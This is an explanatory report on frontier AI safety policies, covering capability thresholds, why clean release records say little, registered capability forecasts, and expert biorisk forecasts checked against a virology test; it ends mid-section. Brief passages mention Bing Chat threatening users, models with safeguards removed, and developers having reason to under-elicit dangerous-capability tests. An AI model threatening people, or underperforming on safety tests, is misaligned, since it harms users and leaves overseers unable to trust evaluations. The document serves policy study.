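# Designing Frontier Safety Policies to Inform Later Regulation

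## Frontier safety policies and what a regulator could learn from them

A frontier safety policy is a document in which an AI developer sets out how it will assess and limit severe risks from its most capable models, such as help with biological weapons or cyberattacks on critical infrastructure. Companies began publishing these documents in September 2023, under different names. Anthropic has a Responsible Scaling Policy, OpenAI has a Preparedness Framework, and Google DeepMind has a Frontier Safety Framework. Twelve developers had published one by December 2025, according to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2024, since updated), a comparison by METR, a nonprofit that specialises in testing AI models.

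The policies began as voluntary documents, and their supporters gave two main reasons for them. First, a company that has publicly tied its next model to better safeguards has a strong motive to build them. Second, companies that tried out tests and safeguards before the law required them would learn what works, which would help legislators write better rules later. Whether this second hope is reasonable depends on the kind of evidence the policies produce.

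### The parts of a policy

Developers usually start from threat models, which are plausible routes from a model's abilities to a catastrophe. METR found three in most policies: help with biological weapons, help with cyberattacks, and the automation of AI research, which could speed up AI development. Some developers add others, such as models copying themselves from server to server, or large-scale manipulation of the public.

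For each threat model, the developer defines a capability threshold, which is the level of dangerous ability at which a model requires stronger safeguards. Anthropic's 2025 threshold for weapons was the ability to "significantly help" people with basic technical backgrounds, such as an undergraduate science degree, make or obtain weapons and use them.

The developer runs dangerous-capability evaluations, which test whether the model could help cause severe harm. The results depend heavily on elicitation, the testers' effort to bring out a model's full ability through prompts, tools and training. A model that fails with a careless prompt may succeed with a good one. Seven of the twelve policies include some commitment on elicitation.

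The safeguards come in two kinds. Some protect the weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, because anyone who steals them can run the model and remove its restrictions. Others govern deployment by training the model to refuse dangerous requests, monitoring what users ask for, and limiting who gets access. All twelve developers describe deployment safeguards, eleven describe security for the weights, and only eight state conditions under which they would stop developing a model.

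The policies also cover governance, meaning who decides, who checks the decision and how the company may change the policy. At OpenAI, for example, a group of internal safety leaders reviews the safeguards and makes recommendations, and the company's leadership makes the final decision.

### An if-then commitment, worked through

A conditional promise, known as an if-then commitment, joins these parts: if a model has ability X, the developer must have safeguards Y in place or delay the model. Holden Karnofsky, who helped develop the idea, worked through an example in a 2024 primer for the Carnegie Endowment, a US think tank.

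His "if" is a model that can advise a malicious amateur well enough to give that person a substantial chance of producing and releasing a catastrophically damaging weapon. The amateur has a college education, perhaps $50,000 and six months, but no deep expertise, and "substantial" means something like more than 10%. His "then" is that the developer may deploy the model only if a determined user would reliably fail to get such advice from it, and may store it only if terrorists would be very unlikely to obtain the weights. A developer that cannot meet both conditions should neither deploy the model nor keep it.

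Establishing the "if" is the hard part. In the ideal experiment, testers would give determined amateurs the model and some basic equipment, tell them to make and release a weapon, and compare their results with those of a group that had only search engines and textbooks. Nobody can run that experiment, so Karnofsky described substitutes, from most to least realistic. Testers can set volunteers laboratory tasks that resemble the hardest steps but involve a harmless pathogen. They can have a human expert play a future model over chat, see where the advice matters most, and build quick automated tests from the transcripts. Or they can ask the model questions about biology and chemistry, which was the usual method when he wrote.

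These easy-to-run tests are better at ruling out a dangerous capability than at confirming one. A model that answers worse than a person without AI is unlikely to replace an expert adviser. But answering well is much easier than the task people fear, so the developer of a model that does so still does not know whether it has crossed the threshold. Karnofsky proposes a buffer, in which safeguards are required once tests show the model getting near the threshold, before anyone can prove that it is there.

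Under its *Preparedness Framework*, OpenAI undertakes not to deploy a model that reaches a "High" threshold until it has sufficiently minimised the associated risks. At a "Critical" threshold, it must also have safeguards during development, whether or not it plans to release the model. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (August 2026) reported preliminary evidence that the company's forthcoming model Astra might meet the Critical threshold for cybersecurity.

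### Where the testbed claim came from

The idea of frontier safety policies goes back to *Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)*, a proposal that METR, then called ARC Evals, published in September 2023. METR credits the researcher Paul Christiano with much of its content and design. Under the proposal, developers would specify the limits beyond which further scaling would be unsafe, the protections they had, the evaluations that would give early warning, their response if a model passed the limits, and how outsiders could hold them to these commitments. Anthropic published the first policy that month, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind had followed by mid-2024. In May 2024, sixteen companies signed up to the UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), and four more joined later. The signatories promised to set thresholds for intolerable risk and, in the extreme,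 not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below those thresholds. The UK government announced that governments at the summit had also agreed to work on shared risk thresholds.

From the start, METR argued that voluntary policies could happen quickly and would "provide a testbed for processes and techniques" that later rules could adopt. In the process it described, more than one developer would adopt a reasonably strong policy within months. Outsiders would compare the policies and criticize their weak points, while developers ran the tests, improved their safeguards and worked out many logistical details. Regulators could then start from field-tested practices and hire people with experience. METR did not expect regulators simply to copy the policies, since outsiders would probably want higher standards than companies set for themselves.

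Karnofsky (2023) argued in *We're Not Ready* that good AI regulation would be very hard to get right, and that when something is hard to design, it makes sense for someone to make a first attempt, learn its shortcomings and try again. (He disclosed in the same essay that he is married to Anthropic's president and had a financial interest in Anthropic and OpenAI through her.) By 2024 he had a rough timetable in which more companies would publish commitments over the next one to two years, formal standards and outside audits would gain ground after that, and regulation could build on whatever had proved practical, conceivably within about two years. Like METR, he insisted throughout that voluntary policies could not replace regulation and that the law should end up stricter.

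In *The promises and perils of voluntary commitments for AI safety*, a 2025 essay, Wildeford points to aviation as a precedent for this path. Airlines adopted safety practices through their industry associations long before federal rules made many of them compulsory. But he also sees limits to the comparison. Aviation had decades to make this transition, and older industries could learn from their disasters. For example, the collapse of a dam at Austin, Pennsylvania, killed 78 people in 1911 and led to the state's first dam safety law. Nobody can plan to learn that way with AI, because its first serious failure might be global.

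### Why a clean record teaches so little

A regulator looking back on the trial will want to know whether a company can run these tests before a release, what they cost, and whether they delay the product. Ordinary practice under the policies answers these questions fairly well, and METR's "logistical details" mostly concern feasibility. The regulator will also want to know whether the policies reduce risk, and which of them reduces it most. The obvious evidence, whether disasters happen, is almost useless for answering this.

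Suppose developers following some policy have released 20 models and no disaster has followed. Let *p* be the true chance of a disaster per release, the same each time and independent from one release to the next. The probability of 20 clean releases is then (1 − *p*)²⁰. To find the highest *p* that is still compatible with the record at 95% confidence, set this equal to 0.05 and solve:

*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/20) ≈ 0.139

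So 20 releases without a disaster are consistent with a true disaster rate of up to about 14% per release, or one in seven.

A regulator therefore cannot rank policies by the absence of disasters. A careful developer whose true disaster rate is 1 in 1,000 releases has a 98% chance of getting through 20 releases without one, and a careless developer whose rate is 1 in 100 has an 82% chance. Most likely both will have clean records, even though one is ten times as dangerous as the other. Lowering the upper limit on the rate to 1% would take about 300 releases without a disaster, and lowering it to 0.1% would take about 3,000. Even these figures are optimistic, because they assume that the rate is constant. Newer models are more capable than older ones, which makes past releases a weak guide to the next.

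*Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) gives the example of the space shuttle Challenger, which flew nine successful missions before it was lost on its tenth, in 1986. Those successes were one reason engineers neglected the safety warnings. By the arithmetic above, nine successful flights are compatible with a failure rate of 28%.

A trial can therefore run for years and produce a lot of experience without showing which policies are good. The danger is that legislators who can see only what is feasible will tend to require what companies already find easy. Karnofsky, who had since joined Anthropic, wrote in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* in 2026 that promising laws required companies to have such a policy but did not come close to requiring specific, ambitious safeguards.

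### Four proposals for a more informative trial

The trial needs evidence that becomes available more often than disasters occur and that can count against a developer. Four proposals would supply some of it.

A registered forecast is a prediction that someone records before the result is known, in a form that others can later score. Developers already make forecasts for internal use. Karnofsky's primer describes a hypothetical company that plans its security work around an estimate of how many years it will take its models to reach a given threshold. If the company published that estimate with a date and a probability, others could see if it turned out to be wrong. Twenty such forecasts can be enough to discredit a developer's judgement about its own models, while 20 releases without a disaster would do little to vindicate it. Suppose a developer registers 20 independent predictions, each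 with 90% confidence, and only 12 come true. If its confidence had been justified, a result that bad would occur less than once in 2,000 tries.

A regulator still cannot use one company's forecasts to compare it with another, and the policies are little help because they define their thresholds differently. METR quotes three developers' thresholds for biological and similar weapons. OpenAI's High threshold is meaningful help to novices beyond what tools available in 2021 could give them. Google DeepMind's concerns additional harm "at severe scale", against a baseline without generative AI. Microsoft has four levels, and a model counts as high-risk if it gives meaningful uplift to someone with, for example, a science education. It isn't obvious which of these is strictest, and each company tests against its own. A common measure is a test or index that someone runs the same way on several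 developers' models to get comparable results. It can be useful without being a perfect proxy for danger, though a poor one could lead every developer to miss the same risks.

Reports of incidents and near misses would add data on failures short of disaster. An incident is an event in which an AI system caused harm or a safeguard failed with real consequences. A near miss could have caused harm but did not, through luck or because a later safeguard held. Near misses are valuable because they are more common. If a disaster requires two independent safeguards to fail on the same release, and each fails one time in ten, then 1 in 100 releases will end in disaster, and a set of 20 releases will probably include none. But exactly one safeguard will fail in 18% of releases, which comes to three or four near misses in the same 20. Real safeguards often fail together for a shared reason, so a regulator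 should not expect actual rates to be this easy to calculate. The number of reports also depends on both how often things go wrong and how willing a company is to admit it. But even a single report can show how a particular safeguard failed.

The fourth proposal concerns the reasoning behind a developer's safety claims. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. The lopsided biology tests show why it matters whether outsiders can read that argument. A developer might find that its model scored below human experts on a set of questions and infer that the model could not guide an amateur through making a weapon. That inference assumes that the questions cover the hard steps, that the testers got the model's best performance out of it, and that nobody will soon improve the model with new tools. In a published safety case, the developer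 states these assumptions, so a biologist who thinks one of them is false can say so before anything goes wrong. A drawback of the format is that the author sets out to reach a particular conclusion. Karnofsky gave this as one reason why Anthropic turned in 2026 to risk reports, which state how much risk a developer's models pose without having to conclude that the models meet a standard.

### The dispute over "evidence-based" policy

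All four proposals assume that better evidence would lead to better rules. Some people who study AI policy distrust those who call for more evidence, and the dispute peaked over SB 1047, a 2024 California bill that would have required developers to write and follow safety policies. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it, calling for an approach based on "empirical evidence and science".

In September 2024, Bommasani, Arora and colleagues argued in *A Path for Science- and Evidence-based AI Policy* that "highly committal" policy should require a high standard of evidence for the risks. They worried that major legislation written without a clear understanding of the risks might do more harm than good. They also asked for a blueprint that would map possible conditions, such as a specific model capability or a demonstrated harm, to candidate policy responses. The news outlet Transformer quickly noted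 that this was close to an if-then commitment. Under such a scheme, no restriction applies until the evidence for it exists, so people who disagree about whether the danger will come can still agree on what to do if it does. Transformer's article ended with the suspicion that those who demand evidence but refuse to say what evidence would change their minds may simply not want regulation.

Casper and his co-authors developed that suspicion into a full reply. They point to the tobacco and fossil fuel industries, which for decades answered calls for regulation with calls for more research. They quote S. J. Green, a former head of research at British American Tobacco, who later wrote that a demand for scientific proof "is always a formula for inaction and delay". Their more interesting point is that companies control much of the evidence. After users found in early 2023 that Microsoft's Bing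 Chat could turn aggressive and threaten them, Microsoft patched the product but never published an account of the technical and institutional choices behind it. Such an account would have helped researchers but hurt Microsoft's public relations. Companies also fund or employ many of the academics who might otherwise check their claims, and lawyers commonly advise firms not to write down the dangers they find, because the documents may surface in court. A government that waits for more evidence under these conditions therefore depends on the firms it may have to regulate to provide it.

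Casper and colleagues distinguish substantive regulation, which limits what developers may do with their systems, from process regulation, which governs how they go about it, mostly by requiring documentation, testing and reporting. They concede that limited evidence can be a legitimate, though not always decisive, reason to postpone substantive rules. But they argue that it is a reason to adopt process rules, because governments get the evidence through them. They list 15 such measures, including independent risk assessments, incident reporting, whistleblower protection and public (if redacted) documentation. In their survey of seven jurisdictions in February 2025, the United States and the United Kingdom each had only one of the 15 fully in place, a government AI institute.

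The other side has changed its position since 2024, or at least its emphasis. In July 2025 Bommasani and 19 co-authors published a paper in *Science* on how policy can speed up the production of evidence. In Stanford HAI's *Top Scholars Call for Evidence-Based Approach to AI Policy* (2025), an interview about the paper, he acknowledged that people have used the desire for evidence "to stymie governance". He wanted companies to be more open about how they mitigate risks, and to have incentives to let outsiders test models before release and publish the results, along with how much time and access the testers had. He also wanted legal protection for researchers who test models in good faith.

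Both positions hold that too little credible evidence exists, that companies keep too much of it to themselves, and that governments should act now to get more through disclosure, outside testing and reports of harm after release. Bommasani and his co-authors discuss incentives for outside testing, while Casper and his colleagues would let governments require it. The larger disagreement is over the burden of proof for substantive rules while the evidence is still coming in. Bommasani and his co-authors fear committing to the wrong rule. Their critics fear that a high standard of proof will never be met because companies have strong reason to prevent it.

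Forecasts, common measures, incident reports and safety cases all concern process, so both camps could support them. But selective disclosure is a greater worry for some of them than for others. A developer acting voluntarily chooses which predictions to register and which near misses to report, and it writes its own safety case. Only a common measure that an outsider runs on a publicly available model is outside the company's control, and the outsider still learns nothing about models the company has not released.

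## OpenAI's registered predictions for GPT-4

OpenAI tried out registered forecasts six months before any company had a frontier safety policy. Its *GPT-4 Technical Report*, released with the model in March 2023, describes how the company predicted some of GPT-4's results from much smaller models, trained with at most a thousandth as much compute (the amount of calculation used in training).

OpenAI's motive was mostly practical. A training run of that size is too expensive to repeat until the settings are right, so the company built its training software to behave predictably across scales and used small runs to check that the large one was going as expected. It also cited safety, saying that a developer with some idea of a model's abilities before training can make better decisions about safeguards and release.

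### Two formulas

The first prediction was about GPT-4's final loss. A language model learns to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word), and the loss measures how badly it does this, so lower is better. OpenAI measured the loss on its own internal code, which it had kept out of the training data, and fitted this curve to the small models:

*L(C)* = *aC*^*b* + *c*

Here *C* is the training compute and *L(C)* is the final loss of a model trained with that compute. The constants *a*, *b* and *c* are estimated from the small models. The exponent *b* is negative, so the first term shrinks as compute grows, and *a* scales that term. If *b* were −0.1, every tenfold increase in compute would cut the first term by about a fifth. The constant *c* is the irreducible loss, which remains no matter how much compute the developer uses, because nobody can predict text perfectly.

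OpenAI based this forecast on small models trained with at most a ten-thousandth of GPT-4's compute. It made the forecast shortly after GPT-4's training run started, without looking at any partial results, and reported that the forecast was highly accurate. It showed the match on a graph but did not give a numerical error.

Loss says little about what a model can do, so OpenAI also predicted results on HumanEval, a test in which a model writes Python functions. A model's pass rate on a problem is the share of its attempts that work. OpenAI found that, over a suitable set of problems, the pass rates roughly followed a second law:

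−*E*[log(pass rate)] = *αC*^(−*k*)

*E* is the average over the problems in the set, log is the natural logarithm, and *C* is training compute, now in units that make GPT-4's compute equal to 1. The constants *α* and *k* are positive and come from the small models. The logarithm of a fraction is negative, so the minus sign makes the left-hand side positive. The left-hand side falls towards zero as the model gets closer to solving every problem on every attempt. *k* determines how fast it falls, and *α* is its value at GPT-4's compute.

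An invented example shows how the extrapolation works. Suppose the left-hand side is 2.0 for a model with a thousandth of the final compute and 1.2 for a model with a hundredth. A tenfold increase in compute has multiplied it by 0.6, and under the law every further tenfold increase does the same. Full compute is two such steps away:

1.2 × 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.432

So *α* is 0.432 and *k* is about 0.22. To turn this back into a pass rate, take *e*^(−0.432), which is about 0.65. The two small models solve a typical problem 14% and 30% of the time, and the law predicts that the large one will solve it about 65% of the time. ("Typical" here means the geometric mean, which is a little below the ordinary average when some problems are harder than others.)

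The forecast is sensitive to small changes in the measurements. If the second value had been 1.3 (a pass rate of 27%) instead of 1.2 (30%), the prediction for the large model would have dropped to 58%. OpenAI also had to extrapolate further than in this example, because the largest of its small models used only a thousandth of GPT-4's compute.

OpenAI set aside the 15 hardest problems and sorted the rest into six groups by how well smaller models had done on them. It registered its predictions before GPT-4 had finished training, using only information from before training began. It plotted the results for the third-easiest group, called its predictions for that group very accurate, and wrote that those for the other five were almost as accurate. The main exception was the easiest group, on which GPT-4 did worse than predicted, though OpenAI did not say by how much. GPT-4 scored 67.0% on HumanEval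 as a whole. This is close to the 65% in the example only by coincidence, and OpenAI did not report a forecast for the overall score.

### What a regulator could have learned

A regulator reading this in 2023 could have concluded that registered forecasts were feasible. A developer had recorded numerical predictions for a commercially useful skill before the model was finished, and most of them were roughly right. The forecasts probably added little cost, since OpenAI wanted the small training runs anyway.

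OpenAI did not say where it had recorded the predictions, so "registered" could mean anything from a deposit with a third party to a file on an internal server. The GPT-4 Technical Report presented the forecasts together with the results, so an outsider cannot check when OpenAI made them or whether it left others out. OpenAI did report its miss on the easiest group of problems, which is some reassurance, because a company that wanted to show only its successes would have omitted it.

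The six groups and the loss make seven forecasts, but these are far from seven independent tests because they all concern one training run and rest on similar curves. OpenAI also published no probabilities with them. The earlier calculation about 20 forecasts therefore doesn't apply, since it requires both independence and a stated confidence. Nobody outside OpenAI could refit the curves, because the company withheld the model's size and training compute, citing competition and safety.

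Another limitation is that HumanEval does not measure danger. A model's ability to write Python functions reveals little about whether it could help someone make a pathogen. Even with a more relevant test, the method would fail for the capabilities a regulator would most want to forecast. The logarithm of zero is undefined, and very low pass rates are hard to measure, so OpenAI restricted the law to problems that every model in the comparison had solved at least once in a large number of attempts. Capability thresholds, however, usually describe things that earlier models cannot do at all. If all the small models fail at the hardest step of making a weapon, their pass rate is zero, so there is no curve to extend. A developer could forecast performance on easier steps instead, but it would then need a separate argument that performance on those steps tracks performance on the hard one.

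Trends can also reverse. OpenAI gave the example of Hindsight Neglect, a task from a competition to find tests on which larger models do worse than smaller ones. GPT-4 did well on it, whereas anyone extrapolating from earlier models would have predicted a further decline.

### Why test scores are harder to predict than loss

*Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?* (Schaeffer, Schoelkopf et al., 2024) traced part of the difficulty to how testers calculate scores. It studied multiple-choice tests, which are common and simple but whose scores are still hard to predict, using five model families and twelve benchmarks.

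To score a multiple-choice question, the tester starts with the probability that the model assigns to the correct answer out of everything it could write next, which is close to the loss. The tester then discards everything except the listed options, rescales their probabilities to add up to one, and marks the question right if the correct option has the highest probability and wrong otherwise.

Multiple-choice scores are hard to predict because they depend on the probability a model gives each wrong answer as well as the right one. In an invented question with two answers, a small model gives the correct answer a probability of 2% and the wrong one 1%. After rescaling, the correct answer has 67%, so the model gets the mark. A larger model gives the correct answer 4% and the wrong one 5%. Its probability for the correct answer has doubled, as a scaling law might have predicted, but the rescaled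 figure has dropped to 44%, so the model loses the mark.

Schaeffer and colleagues measured how much this reduces predictability. For each question in ARC Challenge, a test of school science, they calculated how closely a model's result tracked its training compute. When they used the raw log-probability of the correct answer, about 90% of the questions had a correlation above 0.75. After they restricted the probabilities to the listed options, only about 40% did, and marking each answer right or wrong lowered the correlations further. The other benchmarks showed a similar pattern. Switching to the Brier score, which gives partial credit for probabilities, did not restore the correlations, because it is calculated from the restricted probabilities, which already depend on the wrong answers.

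This mechanism does not explain OpenAI's miss on the easiest group, because HumanEval has no wrong options to choose between. It does suggest why OpenAI's forecasts did as well as they did. OpenAI averaged log pass rates over whole groups of problems, and that average changes smoothly as the model improves. Decisions in a frontier safety policy require at least one more step beyond these scores, because a developer has to turn several test results into a judgement about whether a model has crossed a threshold. A good forecast of the loss can stop being useful at that step.

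### Forecasts from public data

Most outsiders cannot train a series of small models, and they often don't know how much compute a developer has used. Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto (2024), in *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*, proposed a way round both problems, using models that were already public. Different families of models get different amounts of ability out of the same compute, so a single curve relating compute to scores fits them badly. The authors put a measure of general capability in between:

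*S* ≈ *θ* log(*C*) + *ν*

*σ*⁻¹(*E*) ≈ *βS* + *α*

In the first equation, *S* is a model's capability and *C* is its training compute. The constants *θ* and *ν* are specific to the model's family, and *θ* describes how efficiently that family turns compute into capability. In the second equation, *E* is the model's error rate on a harder test, whereas in OpenAI's formula it was an average. The function *σ*⁻¹ is the inverse of an S-shaped curve that keeps predicted error rates between 0 and 1, and *β* and *α* are constants that all the families share. *S* is simplified to one number here, but in the full version it is a short list of numbers.

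To estimate *S*, the researchers collected standard test results for 77 models from 21 families and looked for the combinations of scores that best explained the differences between models. One combination, roughly a weighted average of all the tests, accounted for nearly 80% of the variation, and three together accounted for about 97%. Pooling many tests probably smooths out much of the noise that Schaeffer and colleagues found in individual questions. With these measures, the researchers could use results from models weaker than GPT-3.5 to predict how well GPT-4 would perform as an agent on multi-step tasks.

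GPT-4 already existed by then, so this was a test on held-back data rather than a forecast. But Ruan and colleagues also registered their fitted curves in advance and committed to reporting how well the curves predicted future models, which gives outsiders more to check than OpenAI had offered. The method is limited as an early warning because the second equation predicts a model's score on a hard test from its scores on easy ones, so someone must already have built the model and run the easy tests on it. For a model that does not exist yet, the forecaster first has to guess *S* from the developer's planned compute or from a trend over time.

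Apollo Research's *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities* (2025) took the second route. In February 2025, Apollo, which evaluates AI models, published dated forecasts for the best agents on three tests: SWE-bench Verified (software engineering), Cybench (cybersecurity) and RE-Bench (machine-learning research). Its researchers said they used release dates because the training compute of most frontier models was no longer public. They fitted a straight line from release date to a model's rating on Chatbot Arena, a site where users pick the better of two models' answers, and then an S-shaped curve from that rating to the test score. Before using the method, they compared it with five others on past results from 38 models.

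They made separate forecasts for low elicitation, meaning a simple set of tools and instructions, and for high elicitation, meaning the best setups anyone had reported. RE-Bench had no public high-elicitation results.

| Test | January 2026, low elicitation | January 2026, high elicitation | Expected date of a strong result (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 54% | 87% | 90% around March 2026 (October 2025 to September 2027) |
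| Cybench | 55% | 66% | 90% by December 2026 (April 2026 to April 2029) |
| RE-Bench | 0.73 | none | 1.0, the expert level, around December 2026 (August 2025 to May 2033) |

The dates for the first two tests assume high elicitation. With low elicitation, the forecast for 90% on SWE-bench Verified moves from March 2026 to January 2028.

The high-elicitation forecast for SWE-bench Verified was somewhat too optimistic. Anthropic reported 80.9% for Claude Opus 4.5 in November 2025, one of the best results any developer published that year, but about six points short of the 87% Apollo expected by January. Some of Apollo's researchers had expected the forecast to be too low, because almost all their data came from models that had improved through larger training runs. They thought newer models, which reason at length before answering, might improve faster than the trend.

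The forecasts also differ greatly in how informative they are. The interval for RE-Bench covers almost eight years, so hardly any result could contradict it. On SWE-bench Verified, the gap between low and high elicitation is 33 points, far larger than the error in the forecast. A developer that registered "our next model will score 70%" without fixing the setup could probably reach or come close to that score by adjusting how much effort it put into the test. A useful forecast therefore has to specify the tools, the number of attempts and the budget along with the score. This matters even more for dangerous capabilities, because a developer that has predicted a low score has an additional reason to put little effort into the test.

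### What became of OpenAI's promise

In the GPT-4 report, OpenAI wrote that it planned to "register performance predictions across various capabilities before large model training begins". This was stricter than its practice for GPT-4, where it registered the HumanEval predictions at some point before training ended. OpenAI also hoped the practice of registering predictions before training would become a common goal in the field.

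OpenAI's later safety documents mention forecasts, but mostly for internal use. The first version of its Preparedness Framework, from December 2023, made the Preparedness team responsible for "forecasting of risks" and for reporting to an internal advisory group. Under the April 2025 version, if forecasts suggest that a model might pose a severe risk while still in development, OpenAI will choose a point during training at which to assess it. A model that has reached the Critical level, or is forecast to reach it, needs extra safeguards during development. But OpenAI did not commit to registering these forecasts. For major releases, it promised to publish the scope of its tests, its capability evaluations and its reasons for deploying the model.

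OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, written in 2026 to explain how the company complies with Californian and European rules, has no capability forecasts or timelines either. It describes risk tiers and preset performance levels that indicate a model may have reached the next tier.

These advance levels, which OpenAI calls indicative thresholds, differ from forecasts. In one biology test in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety document for the model it released that September, the model predicts how small changes to a human protein affect the protein's function. OpenAI consulted 14 outside experts and set a preliminary threshold of 0.60, on a scale where 1 is perfect prediction. Astra scored 0.40, and the previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, had scored 0.30. The threshold makes it harder for OpenAI to dismiss a high score after the fact, but outsiders can't tell from it what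 score OpenAI expected. In its biology and cybersecurity assessments, OpenAI compares Astra's scores with thresholds, human experts and earlier models, but not with its own predictions.

OpenAI came closest to a public forecast in *Strengthening cyber resilience as AI capabilities advance*, a post about cybersecurity. Its models' scores on capture-the-flag challenges, which involve breaking into a deliberately vulnerable system, had risen from 27% in August 2025 to 76% that November. OpenAI expected the trend to continue and was preparing as though each new model could reach its High threshold. In March 2026, according to OpenAI's *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026), the company released its first general-purpose model with safeguards for High cyber capability. The preparation therefore made sense, but OpenAI had given no date or probability, and a statement that a model *could* reach a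 threshold would have been consistent with almost any outcome.

There may be good reasons why the promise lapsed. By April 2025, OpenAI was writing that advances in reasoning could give models new abilities with less training, which makes training compute a worse guide to what a model can do. A public forecast would also give competitors a hint about the next model. A company can avoid giving this hint by first publishing a cryptographic fingerprint of its forecast, which fixes the text and the date without revealing the content, and then publishing the forecast when it releases the model.

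Astra shows why this would have been useful. On August 7, 2026, in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities*, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out that Astra had Critical cyber capability. It had reached this conclusion the night before, after expert assessments and several days of tests. It tightened its security and paused internal work on Astra that did not yet meet the new requirements. The following month it determined that Astra had reached the Critical level. In April 2025, OpenAI had expected to update its framework before any model reached that level, but it was still rewriting the framework on August 18, 2026, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026).

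OpenAI's announcement cited no earlier forecast of Astra's cyber capability, though the company may have had one. If it did, it expected the result and was still not ready, and a regulator might respond by requiring safeguards earlier. If it was surprised, the better response would be a wider margin between what the tests show and what the safeguards can handle. Without a registered forecast, nobody outside the company can tell which happened.

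## Expert forecasts about biological risk, checked against a virology test

Forecasters can also try to predict harm itself, not just test scores. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* (2025) collected predictions from 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 superforecasters, people with strong records in geopolitical forecasting tournaments. Most of the experts had doctorates, and 59% had expertise in both biosecurity and laboratory biology. The survey ran from December 2024 to February 2025, according to TIME.

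The participants first estimated the probability that a human-caused epidemic would kill more than 100,000 people in 2028. They then estimated it again under 13 scenarios, each assuming that AI had shown a particular ability in early 2026. For some scenarios, they also estimated the effect of safeguards.

| Assumption | Median expert's estimate for 2028 |
|---|---|
| None | 0.3% |
| AI matches a top team of virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test | 1.5% |
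| AI enables half of non-experts to make live influenza virus | 1.25% |
| The same influenza scenario, with safeguards | 0.4% |

Under the safeguards, AI companies would keep their models' weights private and protect the models against jailbreaks (prompts that get round a model's refusals), and the law would require companies that make custom DNA to screen their customers and orders. The 0.4% should be compared with the 1.25% above it, because the experts estimated the effect of safeguards in the influenza scenario, not the virology-test one.

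The influenza scenario oddly has the lower of the two figures, even though enabling half of all non-experts to make a live virus sounds like a much bigger change than answering virology questions well. The gap may just be noise, or the experts may have taken a high test score as a sign of help with worse pathogens than influenza. Either way, the figures are too uncertain to support fine distinctions.

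### What a conditional forecast commits someone to

Suppose one expert gives both the 0.3% and the 1.5%. The overall risk must be at least the probability that AI passes the test multiplied by the risk if it does:

0.3% ≥ *P*(pass) × 1.5%

So this expert thinks there is at most a 20% chance that AI will pass by early 2026. If AI does pass by then, an expert who stands by the earlier answer should raise the estimate to 1.5%. The 20% limit does not necessarily apply to group medians, because the median answer to each question may come from a different person.

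Conditional forecasts are attractive as evidence for policy because, like if-then commitments, they let people say how they would react to a result before they have a stake in explaining it away. Legislators can also see which results would matter most to the experts, and developers can then run the relevant tests.

### The test and its two human baselines

SecureBio's *AIs can provide expert-level virology assistance* describes the nonprofit's Virology Capabilities Test, which has 322 questions about practical laboratory problems. Of these questions, 221 include an image. A typical question describes an experiment that has gone wrong and asks what caused the problem or what to do next. Virologists wrote the questions from their own experience, and other experts reviewed them without knowing who had written them. SecureBio then removed any that non-experts could answer by searching the web.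 The test concentrates on methods that could be used for both medicine and weapons, but leaves out some material SecureBio judged too hazardous.

For the first baseline, individual virologists answered questions matched to their specialities and averaged 22.1%. OpenAI's o3 scored 43.8% on the whole test and outperformed 94% of the virologists on the questions each had answered. The experts' low average may reflect the way the answer key was made rather than a lack of competence, because the key records what a few virologists agreed on, and one person's judgement often differs from that. SecureBio also found some questions on which several AI models' answers consistently differed from the key, so the test may become less reliable as models surpass the people who wrote it.

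The forecasting study used a harder baseline, the best of five teams of virologists. The full paper, *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*, reports that the median respondent expected AI to match that team only after 2030. The institute and SecureBio then tested the teams and found that o3 had matched the best one by April 2025, about two months after the survey closed.

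Part of this error was about what AI models could already do. Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro, released in February 2024, ten months before the survey began, outscored the median individual virologist on the test, but SecureBio didn't publish the results until April 2025. Experts who had seen them would probably have given earlier dates.

### Scoring a forecast

A common way to score a probability is the Brier score:

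(*p* − *o*)²

Here *p* is the stated probability, and *o* is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. A score of 0 is perfect and 1 is the worst possible. If the event happens, a forecast of 10% scores (0.1 − 1)² = 0.81, and a forecast of 90% scores 0.01. A forecast of 50% scores 0.25 whether or not the event happens.

The score also rewards honesty. If a forecaster believes that the probability is *q* but states *p*, the score they should expect is

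*q*(1 − *p*)² + (1 − *q*)*p*² = (*p* − *q*)² + *q*(1 − *q*)

Only the first term depends on what the forecaster states, and it is smallest when *p* equals *q*, so exaggerating in either direction makes the expected score worse.

The virology forecast was a date, so it can't be given a Brier score directly. But anyone whose median date was after 2030 must have given less than a 50% chance that AI would match the team by the end of 2025, which would score worse than 0.25. A forecast of 10% would have scored 0.81.

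Scoring works much less well for the epidemic itself. If no such epidemic happens in 2028, a forecast of 0.3% will score 0.000009 and one of 1.5% will score 0.000225, so both will look almost perfect. Ten years without an epidemic would hardly distinguish them either, since the chance of that is 97% at the lower annual risk and 86% at the higher. Another problem with conditional forecasts is that only one branch comes true, so nobody will observe a 2028 in which AI failed the virology test.

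The check showed that the experts were wrong about when AI would reach a certain score on the virology test, but it could not establish whether 0.3% was the right starting point or whether a good score makes an epidemic five times as likely.

### From test answers to the laboratory

It is easier to examine one assumption behind the 1.5%, that a model which answers virology questions well can help people do the work. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) tested a version of it in a randomised trial at Active Site, a nonprofit, reported in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. For eight weeks in the summer of 2025, 153 novices attempted laboratory tasks that together resemble rebuilding a virus from its genetic sequence. All of them had the internet, and one of the two groups also had several AI models, some with their biological safeguards removed.

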